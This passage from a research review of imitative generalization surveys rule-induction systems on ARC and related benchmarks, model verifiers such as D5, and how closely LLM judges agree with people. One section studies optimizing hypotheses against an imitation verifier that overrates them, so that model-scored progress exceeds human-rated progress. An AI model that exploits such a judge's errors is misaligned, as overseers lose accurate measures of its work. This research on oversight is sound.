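| Summarized | Condenses its 64 rules into eight, then writes programs | 30% |
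| Human-selected | Writes programs for the rule a person picked from its 64 | 33% |
| Human-written | Writes programs for rules that people wrote for an earlier dataset | 45% |

For comparison, an older search program that combines hand-designed grid operations, with no language model, solved 43%.

The code matters even when the rule is good. When GPT-4 wrote the output grid directly from a rule in words, it solved 19% of the puzzles, whether the rule was its own or a person's. Turning the human-written rules into programs raised this to 45%.

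Stating the rule in words before writing a program also helped on some other tasks. On one-dimensional versions of ARC puzzles, direct answers solved 39.6%, programs alone 61.1%, and programs written from a stated rule 73.1%. On List Functions, where the task is to turn one list of numbers into another, the figures were 31%, 59% and 69%. On text-editing tasks like those that spreadsheets automate, GPT-4 solved 94.3% with or without a stated rule, so there was little room for improvement.

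### What the person contributed

The human-selected condition comes closest to imitative generalization because a person judges which candidate rules GPT-4 should turn into programs. The person found a correct rule among the 64 candidates for 49 of the 100 puzzles, and GPT-4 turned 33 of those rules into working programs. Most of the 67 failures were therefore the 51 puzzles for which the person found no correct rule.

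However, the person was not supplying a prior, because checking whether a rule is correct means comparing it with the examples, which a program can also do. In only one puzzle, a program reproduced every example but failed on the new input, so Wang and colleagues treat the 33% as roughly the least that testing all 64 rules would achieve. They used a person mainly to save money, since testing one rule cost up to $1.50, or up to $96 per puzzle for all 64. The person's choices also beat GPT-4's own shortlist by only three puzzles, and the shortlist had an obvious weakness, since condensing made some rules vague and dropped others. This is only weak evidence that human judgment leads to better rules. Besides, people can solve most ARC puzzles without help, whereas imitative generalization is meant for questions they can't answer.

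Replacing the person with GPT-3 worked badly. The team used GPT-3 to estimate how probable the examples were under each rule, which is the likelihood in Barnes's scheme, and ranked the rules by that estimate. They tested this on 21 puzzles for which GPT-4 had written a correct rule, and the correct rule ranked in the top 16 of the 64 for only 10 of them.

Human-written rules did best, partly because people had written one for every puzzle, while GPT-4 had generated a correct one for only about half. *Hypothesis Search* describes the human-selected and human-written conditions as on par. That was true of an earlier run on 40 puzzles, where both reached 37.5%, but in the larger run human-written rules led by 12 points.

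A text that is clear to people can also mislead a model. One human-written rule referred to a "color pattern" on the left of the grid, and GPT-4 wrote a program that treated the first three columns as the pattern. GPT-4's own rule for that puzzle described a 3×3 coloured square and led to a correct program. So whether a Z works depends on who reads it, which matters for a scheme that uses models in place of human readers.

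### Good proposals, poor application

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, examined more closely whether a model can follow the rules it writes. GPT-4 proposes up to five rules at a time. A symbolic interpreter, a program that applies a rule mechanically, runs each one on the examples, and the rule's score is the share of outputs it gets right:

s(h) = (1/k) Σ 1[I(h)(x) = y], summed over the k examples

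Here h is the text of the rule, I(h) is the function the interpreter produces from it, and the bracket equals 1 when the output is correct. GPT-4 is then given the best rule's mistakes and revises the rule, for up to three rounds. Like a reader of Z, the interpreter never receives the examples, so the rule has to contain everything needed to get the answer.

The team used four sets of tasks:

- In ACRE, the model has to work out which objects switch on a light.
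- In MiniSCAN, it translates phrases in an invented language. If "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" repeats the word before it three times, "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE.
- List Functions is the set of number-list tasks that Wang and colleagues also used.
- MiniARC consists of puzzles like ARC's on 5×5 grids.

For the last two, GPT-4 translates its rule into Python, which the computer then runs. The table gives the share of tasks in which the answer to every new example was correct.

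| Tasks | Direct answers | GPT-4's rule, run by the interpreter | GPT-4's rule, applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 28.0% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 0.0% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| List Functions | 39.6% | 61.2% | 50.0% |
| MiniARC | 13.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

GPT-4 could thus write a correct grammar for an invented language and then fail to translate with it. The fall from 85% to zero somewhat exaggerates the problem, though, because each MiniSCAN task has ten new phrases and counts as solved only if all ten are translated correctly. Accuracy on individual phrases fell from 93.3% to 67.6%. If errors were independent, a model that got 67.6% of phrases right would get all ten right only about 2% of the time. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did not help, and on ACRE it cut the share of solved tasks from 47% to 25%. GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 also applied their own rules less accurately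 than the interpreter did on nearly every set of tasks.

So in imitative generalization, z can score badly either because it is wrong or because the model that imitates human readers can't follow it. A search that relied on the 2023 GPT-4 as its reader would have rejected many correct grammars.

Another weakness was that GPT-4 tended to patch a failed rule by adding an exception and seldom started again. In one case, it changed "Remove the value 2 from the input list" to a rule that removes the value 6 if it is present and otherwise the value 2. Such a patch has the same fault as the exception for yellow grids, but it improves the score on the examples, which includes no penalty for that fault. Qiu and colleagues suspect a similar problem in MiniSCAN, where proposing five rules per round solved fewer tasks than proposing one (85% against 95%). The best-scoring of the five rules may fit the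 examples too closely.

Exact scoring also works poorly when the data contain mistakes. When the researchers corrupted one of the eight examples in each List Functions task, the share of tasks Claude 2 solved fell from 36.0% to 13.2%. In the husky example, each label had a probability of 0.95 under the right instruction, so a mislabelled photograph would have counted against that instruction without ruling it out. A scoring rule for Z needs similar tolerance because human labels contain errors.

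### How models' rules differ from people's

Qiu and colleagues also had crowdworkers write rules for 50 List Functions tasks and 50 MiniARC tasks. Other crowdworkers compared these rules with GPT-4's for clarity and fit to the examples. On List Functions, GPT-4's rules were about as clear as people's but sometimes fitted the examples less well. On MiniARC, people's rules were much clearer and fitted the examples much better.

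The human-written rules for the grids drew on everyday knowledge. For one puzzle, a crowdworker wrote that the yellow object slides down and that any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. GPT-4's rule for the same puzzle listed conditions on which cells contain a 4 or a 1 and what their neighbours contain. It reads like a description of the examples with no underlying concept, so a person would have little basis for calling it plausible.

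Hints about movement, shapes and common sense made some of GPT-4's MiniARC rules more readable, with phrases like "mirrored along its main diagonal". But the share of solved tasks stayed at 14.6%, so the hints did not make the rules more accurate, at least for a model this weak at visual puzzles. The researchers suggest that readable rules may be harder to make precise because human language is expressive but ambiguous.

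The crowdworkers agreed moderately on whether a rule fit the examples but barely on whether it was clear. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for fit and 0.13 for clarity. This limits the ratings as evidence, because clarity is probably closer than fit to what people would judge when assigning a prior to a rule.

Corrupted examples also made people's rules worse. Without a warning, the share of rules that raters preferred or found equally good at fitting the examples fell by 57.6% for GPT-4 and 38.9% for people. With a warning that some examples might be wrong, the drops were almost the same, at 31.3% for GPT-4 and 33.6% for people.

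### Why written and unwritten rules solve different puzzles

A model can also solve these tasks without writing a rule. On MiniARC, direct answers got 33.1% of individual grids right, compared with 18.7% for written rules, though the rules solved slightly more whole tasks. The rule a model writes may also have little to do with how it answers. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) found a small positive correlation in OpenAI's GPT models between stating correct hypotheses about vocabulary and translating well, but none in the other domains it tested.

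The cleanest comparison comes from *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Induction finds a function f that reproduces the examples, then computes the answer for a new input x as f(x). Transduction predicts the answer directly from the examples and x, without finding f. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, one to write Python programs for induction and the other to write output grids for transduction.

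Both copies learned from the same artificial puzzles. The team wrote 100 programs by hand, later 160, each with a description in words, and had larger language models vary and recombine them into as many as 400,000 puzzles. Although the two copies also started from the same model, each failed on most of the ARC puzzles that the other solved. This was not luck, since the pattern stayed much the same when the researchers retrained the models from different random starting points.

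In the largest version, induction solved 38.00% of ARC's 400 public validation puzzles and transduction solved 43.00%. A combined system, which used a program if one fitted the examples and direct prediction otherwise, solved 56.75%, so at most about 24% of the puzzles can have been solved by both methods. The average person solves 60.2% of the puzzles, and the best solves 97.8%.

Which method did better depended on the kind of concept. Programs did better at counting and at puzzles that combine several steps, because code carries out each step exactly. Direct prediction did better at perceptual judgments, such as whether a shape is more horizontal than vertical. People make that judgment at a glance, but a programmer would have to write a definition that works for every irregular shape.

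In induction, a computer can test each program on the examples and keep sampling until one fits, so induction improved as the team generated more programs, up to 20,000 per puzzle. Direct prediction always gives an answer, but the examples can't show whether it is right. When induction was limited to a few hundred programs, it solved only 4% of the competition's private puzzles, while direct prediction solved 18%.

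Even a program that fits can be wrong. About 9% of the programs that reproduced all the examples failed on the new input. In about half of these cases, most of the fitting programs still agreed on the correct answer, so a majority vote would have fixed the error. Such a vote quietly brings in a prior, because it favours whatever rules the model tends to write. Li and colleagues say openly that their hand-written programs give the system its prior. People chose those programs as good solutions, which makes this closer to a human-endorsed prior than most of these systems come. But nobody judged the 400,000 variations one by one, and the result still differed from human expectations: the models beat people on the hardest fifth of the puzzles and fell behind them on the easiest fifth. (Later experiments weigh candidate rules by plausibility explicitly, using Bayes' rule.)

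These results are relevant to Barnes's worry that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. The rules were written in Python, and English might capture some of the perceptual judgments that Python could not, but a system limited to explicit rules would have missed a large share of what the same model could learn from the same puzzles. The combined system makes up for this by relying on the network whenever no rule fits, which is what imitative generalization is supposed to avoid.

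The two approaches were still complementary in 2026. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver that searches for short, readable programs without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, better than either system alone.

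### Instructions in plain English

Li and colleagues suggested writing programs in a language whose basic operations are not purely symbolic. In 2025, Jeremy Berman built a system that comes close to this. It uses programs written in English, which a language model runs.

Berman's 2024 system generated many candidate Python functions, ranked them by how well they did on the examples, and had a model write improved versions of the best ones. It solved 53.6% of a set of 100 puzzles from the original ARC, according to *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* explains that many of the transformations in ARC-AGI-2 were too complex to express elegantly in Python and would have led to brittle code. The new system keeps the evolutionary search but works on plain-English instructions.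 It scores each set of instructions by having a second model apply them to the example inputs. It set a record of 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *New top score on ARC-AGI-2-pub (29.4%)* (2025).

This design depends on a model following written rules, so in 2023 it would have run into the problem that Qiu and colleagues found. According to an account of the system in the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the design became workable because stronger reasoning models could check such descriptions reliably enough.

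Berman's system is the most like imitative generalization of the systems for exact puzzles described here. Each hypothesis is an English text, scored by what a reader does with it. But the reader is a model that nobody trained to imitate people, and the selection has no separate term for plausibility, so an instruction full of odd exceptions is kept if the model that applies it gets the right grids. Prompt optimization uses the same loop of scoring and rewriting a text, where the text is a model's own instructions.

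### The benchmarks at the end of 2026

Two other benchmarks from 2025 test whether models can find rules outside ARC. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses rules from the subregular hierarchy, a mathematical ranking of relatively simple functions. In the lowest classes, each piece of the output depends only on a few nearby symbols. Even the most advanced models of early 2025 struggled with rules in these classes. Evidently, a mathematically simple rule can still be hard for a language model to find, although this result is old by the field's standards.

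HypoBench, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, contains 194 datasets and accepts hypotheses in any form. That makes it more like the problems imitative generalization is meant for, but harder to score, because an interpreter can't run an open-ended hypothesis and compare outputs. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that existing tests with real data generally lack a fully specified mechanism behind the observations. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a hypothesis identifies the true cause or only something correlated with it.

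Scores on ARC have risen quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By December 2025, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and four teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

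ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games that have no stated rules or goal. An agent has to act to get any examples. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

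Some of the top systems use explicit hypotheses. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open-weight Qwen model. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs, and another inspects and revises their answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions. It then writes the confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses into files, which it can still read after its working memory fills up and is reset. The system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder attributes these results to many design and training choices, so we can't tell from the scores how much the written hypotheses contribute.

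Comparing two ways of running ARC-AGI-3 gives a rough idea of what written notes can leave out. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Some companies also supply an adapter that carries the model's reasoning state from one move to the next. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with the adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The adapters may help in other ways too, but gaps this large suggest that models work out a good deal about a game that they leave out of their notes.

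## Testing hypotheses with human judges and with models that imitate them

A computer can run a program on a pair of grids and check the output exactly, but someone has to read an airline review to decide whether it "mentions lack of legroom". Imitative generalization leaves most of this reading to a model that imitates people, so the model's judgments have to match people's closely, even while a search optimizes hypotheses against them.

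*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from both people and a model for some of the same hypotheses, so the two can be compared. Its system, D5, extends the 2022 system, which searches for a sentence that distinguishes two collections of texts, here called corpus A and corpus B. In D5, the user also states a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and the verifier judges one text at a time instead of a pair.

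### Two scores for one sentence

For a hypothesis h and a text x, T(h, x) is how certain people are that h is true of x. Three crowdworkers read both and choose "Certainly Yes" (1), "Likely Yes" (0.75), "Neutral" (0.5), "Likely No" (0.25) or "Certainly No" (0), and T is the average. A sixth option, for confusing cases, adds two scores of 0.5, so it pulls the average towards the middle more strongly than "Neutral" does. The validity of h is the difference between the two corpora:

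V(h) = (average T(h, x) over texts in A) − (average T(h, x) over texts in B)

V′ is the same difference with T replaced by T′, the verifier's estimate of what the crowdworkers would answer. The verifier is Flan-T5, which the team fine-tuned on crowdworkers' ratings of 3,138 hypothesis-text pairs. When they ran D5 on a problem, they used a version of the verifier that had not been trained on that problem.

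Suppose A contains reviews of a budget airline, B contains reviews of its parent company, and h is "mentions lack of legroom". The reviews and numbers below are invented.

| Review | Corpus | Crowdworkers' answers | T | T′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My knees touched the seat in front | A | Certainly Yes, Certainly Yes, Likely Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Cramped and miserable | A | Likely Yes, Likely No, Confusing | 0.50 | 0.9 |
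| The seats were awful | A | Likely No, Likely No, Neutral | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Rude crew | A | Certainly No (all three) | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| A bit tight in the middle seat | B | Likely Yes, Neutral, Likely No | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Room to stretch out | B | Certainly No (all three) | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Lovely breakfast | B | Certainly No (all three) | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Two hours late | B | Certainly No (all three) | 0.00 | 0.0 |

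Here V is 0.44 − 0.13 = 0.31, and V′ is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. Most of the gap comes from two complaints about bad seats, which the verifier counts as complaints about legroom. People make this mistake too, and the instructions to the crowdworkers warn against it with the example of a review that praises the flight and the staff but doesn't mention breakfast, and so doesn't satisfy "mentions that the breakfast is good on the airline".

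V runs from −1 to 1, and a small positive value means the property helps only a little in telling which of two texts came from A. Suppose each text either has the property or lacks it, and someone guesses that the text with the property came from A, flipping a coin if both texts have it or neither does. That person is right with probability (1 + V)/2, so a V of 0.31 corresponds to 66% correct guesses.

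### A test with known answers

The team spent nine months collecting 675 real problems, with 4.4 million different texts in total. The problems involve comparing, for example, successful and failed startups' descriptions of themselves, lies and honest statements in the game Diplomacy, and the questions that one language model gets right and another gets wrong. Each corpus is split in half. The system only has access to the exploration half, and people compute V on the validation half, so a hypothesis can't score well with them just by fitting oddities in the texts that inspired it.

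Nobody knows the right answers to these problems, so Zhong and colleagues also built 300 artificial ones. In each, the two corpora differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the goal. Corpus A might be entirely in English and corpus B entirely in French, and 60% to 100% of A might be about sport and the same share of B about art. If the goal is to compare topics, the right answer is that A is about sport. The researchers varied the proposer, the goal and the verifier, which gives eight conditions. Without the verifier, the system output one of the proposer's hypotheses at random. The table shows how often another language model, Claude v1.3, judged that the output meant the same as the right answer.

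| Proposer | Goal and verifier | Verifier only | Goal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 12% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 15% | 8% | 5% |

When the prompt included the goal, the verifier roughly tripled the success rate of both proposers. Even the best system was usually wrong by this strict standard, but its success rate was 53% when similar answers also counted.

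The verifier can't replace the goal. "Is in English" is true of every text in A and of none in B, so it has a perfect V of 1 and scores at least as high as the right answer. (Many problems also came with one or two example hypotheses of the right type, which may explain how GPT-4 got 15% without the goal.) Stating the goal therefore does part of what a prior would do, by steering the system away from a hypothesis that fits perfectly but answers a different question. But the human ratings measure relevance rather than plausibility, because the instructions tell people to assume that a hypothesis is true and then judge whether it would matter.

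Stating the goal in the prompt also helped on real problems. Three of the researchers rated 400 GPT-3 hypotheses without knowing which came from prompts that included the goal. They rated 79% of the hypotheses fully relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56), although each separately found the same effect.

When crowdworkers rated the same hypotheses, the average difference was much smaller, and their ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the researchers'. GPT-4, a 2023 model, imitated the researchers better on this question, with a correlation of 0.45. Anyone who trains a model to imitate human judgment has to choose whose judgment to imitate, and cheap judgments from crowdworkers may be a poor substitute for those of people who understand the purpose of the task.

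### How closely the estimate follows people

D5 produced 3,296 hypotheses that passed its own test on the real problems. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers picked 21 that seemed relevant, needed no expertise to judge and were likely to reach statistical significance with fewer than 200 texts. Checking these cost about $1,500, and the ratings confirmed 13. The other eight may have been false, or true with effects too small for the sample to detect.

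Across the 13 hypotheses, V′ and V had a rank correlation of 0.71. This is encouraging but imprecise, since with so few hypotheses the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.9. The correlation also leaves out the eight hypotheses that people did not confirm, which may include the verifier's worst mistakes.

V′ was higher than V in all 13 cases, with an average of 0.29 against 0.12. Some of this may be a matter of scale, because hesitant or careless crowdworkers pull T towards 0.5 for both corpora, which shrinks V. But the exaggeration also varied a lot:

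| Hypothesis | Comparison | V′ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses coronavirus-related topics | Headlines from 2020 and 2019 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Mentions children or family | Happy moments described by women and by men | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | Reviews of Air Canada's budget airline and of Air Canada | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Contains keywords related to business, finance or trading | Tweets by bots and by people | 0.35 | 0.08 |
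| Uses vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling | One cluster of poems and other poems | 0.45 | 0.09 |

A search guided by V′ would rank the sentence about vivid imagery above the one about coronavirus, although the second is more than twice as valid according to people's ratings. Vagueness might explain why V′ and people's ratings disagree on the poems, but it doesn't explain why they disagree on the legroom reviews. Zhong and colleagues describe V′ as informative but unreliable.

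### Training against the imitation

A search for Z would put far more pressure on the verifier than choosing among 60 candidates does. The D5 paper includes a small experiment in which a model learns to write hypotheses with a high V′. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-3, so they used Flan-T5 and made the problems easier. Each problem shows four texts from one cluster and four from another. In the paper's simplified example, one group is dog, cat, pig and cow, and the other is phone, laptop, desk and cup. A good answer is "mentions an animal".

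Flan-T5 wrote eight hypotheses for each of 30,000 such problems, scored them, and was then trained to give the one with the highest V′ as its answer. The team tested the trained model on texts from other sources, using 1,500 problems to measure V′ and 200 to measure V.

| Score | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V′ (the model's estimate) | 0.22 | 0.37 | +0.15 |
| V (people's ratings) | 0.07 | 0.10 | +0.03 |

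The model's own estimate of its progress was five times the progress that people found. Most of this discrepancy comes from an exaggeration that was there before training, when V was only about a third of V′. If that ratio had stayed the same, V would have risen to about 0.12 instead of 0.10. The remaining 0.02 is too small to interpret with 200 problems and rounded figures, so the results don't establish that Flan-T5 learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

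People's ratings improved (p = 0.02), so optimizing against the imitation had some real benefit. But the optimization was mild, with one round of training on the best of eight candidates. V′ favors both good hypotheses and hypotheses that the verifier overrates. Under a stronger search, more of the selected hypotheses could be overrated ones, and V could stall or fall while V′ kept rising. The experiment doesn't show whether or when that would happen.

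The design also differs from Barnes's in that one model both wrote and scored the hypotheses, so any misunderstanding of a phrase could affect both steps. The training loop had no new human ratings, which Barnes's search would keep collecting.

### Newer models as judges

Flan-T5 is a weak model by current standards. Developers now routinely use stronger models to grade AI answers against written criteria, which is the same task of deciding whether a text fits a description. Several recent projects have compared these models' grades with human judgments.

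On everyday criteria, models' judgments come close to people's. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests AI responses for undesirable behaviour, a model judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another on 88.9% (kappa 0.76). *The Culture Within* (2026) had models and people decide whether responses followed a documented cultural norm, and found agreement of 86–87%.

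The remaining errors were mostly cases where the models were stricter than people. In *The Culture Within*, the annotators counted 59% of responses as following the norm, while the two model judges counted about 49%. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) also found models stricter than human experts about whether a research plan met a criterion, probably because the models and experts treated partly met criteria differently.

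The evidence from medicine is more mixed. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, includes physicians' verdicts on whether AI answers meet 34 written criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 of these judgments, each with verdicts from two to five physicians. Gemma agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with one another, scoring 0.698 to their 0.672 on macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found the opposite on just 52 cases, where physicians scored 0.728 and model graders scored 0.667 to 0.674.

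A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, even if it knows no more medicine than they do. If 80% of physicians would say that an answer meets a criterion, two physicians picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random physician 80% of the time. This is partly good for imitative generalization, which aims to predict what people would say, but the model's answers don't show how divided people are.

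High average agreement can hide poor performance on hard cases. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases in which a judge must decide whether a response satisfies one criterion. A case went into the easy set if four models disagreed at first but reached the same verdict when they considered the criterion on its own. If the four still disagreed, two reasoning models reviewed their arguments, and the case went into the hard set if those two agreed. On the easy set, the best judges had a balanced accuracy of about 90%, where guessing gives 50%. On the hard set, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 56%, GPT-5.1 got 72% and o3 got 85%.

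OpenAI's o3 had an advantage on the hard set because it was one of the two models that supplied the labels. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels on 85% of a sample of 160 cases, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Newer models may well do better. Still, a search for Z would tend to produce borderline cases like these, because a text that is slightly wrong in a way the verifier misses gets the same score as a correct one.

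The wording of a criterion can also affect the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the criterion's text alone predicts model judges' verdicts better than chance. Some of this is expected, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If a verifier outputs "yes" too readily for a particular phrasing, V′ is partly protected, because errors of the same size on both corpora cancel in the subtraction. Barnes's likelihood has no such subtraction, so the same error would change the score of Z.

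### When people disagree about what a sentence means

A model that imitates human judgment can't be more definite than that judgment. Zhong and colleagues show that a hypothesis may seem clear until people apply it to individual texts. Their example is "mentions people", which is ambiguous for "I woke up this morning" because the only person that sentence mentions is the speaker.

Other hypotheses are clear only to specialists. Crowdworkers can't reliably tell whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable", or whether someone's account of taking drugs involves psychedelics. Asking experts helps, but they disagree too. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians judging the same medical answer agreed on 75.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. This matters for any Z that would teach people to answer expert questions, because errors in applying Z would add to errors in Z itself.

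Disagreement between judges is hard to measure. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether an analysis of a human rights case contained a given step, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. Nearly every analysis contained the steps, so annotators who answered "yes" almost automatically would have agreed about 96.5% of the time by chance. A verifier that always output "yes" would also have had high raw agreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that when an item has several reasonable ratings, the way researchers collect human answers can change which model judge seems best.

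The D5 paper suggested having a language model rewrite ambiguous hypotheses more specifically, for instance by changing "mentions people" to "mentions one or more humans". *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a version of this idea on rating instructions. Five model judges applied the instructions, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most. As a control, it rewrote the same number of other clauses.

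On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the control clauses had almost no effect. But agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical answers and conversations, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. In all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the control clauses, although the differences could be due to chance.

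The models had apparently come to read the disputed clauses the same way, but their reading was no closer to the experts'. Refining Z this way could produce a text that every verifier applies consistently but that people would apply differently. Barnes's likelihood can at least express disagreement over how to apply a sentence, because it is a probability. If half of all readers would apply a sentence one way and half the other, the imitating model should output about 0.5.

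### Whether people can use what models write

In the last step of imitative generalization, people read Z* and use it to answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Literature Meets Data*, tested something similar on two tasks that people find hard, spotting fake hotel reviews and AI-written stories. Language models wrote the hypotheses from labelled examples and summaries of research papers.

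The team recruited 60 people online and randomly assigned them to work with three of these hypotheses or with none. Each person judged 14 texts and earned a $0.10 bonus for every correct answer.

| Task | Without hypotheses | With three hypotheses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 57.14% | 64.58% | 0.04 |
| Stories written by GPT-4o mini | 58.86% | 73.05% | 0.01 |

The hypotheses helped people get about one more review right out of 14, and about two more stories out of 14. Participants reported using at least one hypothesis more than 90% of the time. The most popular hypothesis for the stories was that human writing is more conversational and colloquial, while AI writing is more formal and uses fewer idioms.

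The low scores in the control group make this a closer match to imitative generalization than the grid puzzles were. The scores also fit other findings. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites an earlier study of interview transcripts in which untrained judges detected deception 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish AI-written news articles from human-written ones.

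The evidence is still thin. Liu and colleagues call their human experiment a proof of concept, and its p-value for reviews is only just below the usual significance threshold. They chose the three hypotheses by hand from those whose removal most reduced a model's accuracy. The control group received no advice, so the experiment can't separate the value of these particular hypotheses from the effect of having any sensible checklist, and it doesn't show whether advice written by a person would have worked as well.

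*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared machine-written and expert-written explanations as ways to teach people a strategy that a program had learned. The strategy was for choosing informative examples. One group read explanations from a language-model pipeline, another read short explanations that experts had written from the same learned programs, and a control group learned by practice alone. All three groups got feedback on their answers. The pipeline's explanations produced no detectable improvement over practice alone (p = 0.75). In follow-up tests, the group that read the expert-written explanations did significantly better than both other groups, by about one standard deviation.

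## Weighing hypotheses by what people find plausible

Most of the systems described so far keep any hypothesis that fits the data, however odd. Imitative generalization also needs a prior that reflects how plausible people find each hypothesis. Cognitive scientists have studied such judgments for decades, because people who learn a concept from a few examples prefer some explanations to others that fit equally well. One of their standard experiments is the number game.

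### The number game

*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (Tenenbaum, 1999) reports ratings from eight people who played a game with a computer program. The program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, according to a simple concept such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 30 and 45". The player sees a few accepted numbers and rates how likely the program is to accept others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated nearly every other number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. After seeing only 16, they were much less certain, but they thought 8 more likely than 9, and 17 more likely than 87.

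The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 don't prove that the concept is powers of two, since they are all even numbers too. Tenenbaum's explanation assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. If hypothesis h has |h| members, each draw has probability 1/|h|, so for n examples X:

P(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if every example belongs to h, and 0 otherwise

There are seven powers of two up to 100 (counting 1) and 50 even numbers. The four examples are therefore (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600, times as probable under "powers of two" as under "even numbers". If the concept were "even numbers", drawing four powers of two would be very unlikely. With 16 as the only example, the ratio is only about 7.

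But the same formula favours even narrower hypotheses. "Powers of two except 32" has six members, which makes the examples 1.85 times as probable as under "powers of two". "Only 2, 8, 16 and 64" makes them 9.4 times as probable. The likelihood can't rule out these hypotheses, so ruling them out requires a prior. The priors in the table's fifth column are invented, and the rest of the prior probability belongs to hypotheses that the examples contradict. The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis once the examples are known.

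| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood | Posterior if all four have equal priors | Invented prior | Posterior with that prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.00000016 | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Powers of two | 7 | 0.00042 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.988 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 6 | 0.00077 | 0.15 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 0.0039 | 0.77 | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

With equal priors, the program has an 8% chance of accepting 32. With the invented priors, the chance is 99%, which is close to what people say.

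A fairly weak prior is enough here, because a penalty of ten to one outweighs the advantage of either odd hypothesis. More examples would also help. If the concept is powers of two, 32 has only about a 5% chance of not appearing in 20 further draws, and once it appears, the exception is refuted. In the husky example, by contrast, extra photographs of the same sort would never refute the snow rule, so rejecting it depends more on the prior.

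Tenenbaum wrote his prior by hand. It covers 5,083 hypotheses and gives half the total probability to mathematical properties and half to intervals of consecutive numbers. Rules with unusual exceptions are not on the list, so their prior is zero. *Bayesian Concept Learning*, a set of course notes from Ben-Gurion University, includes such rules with a very low prior, but says this ranking is hard to justify because it rests on subjective criteria.

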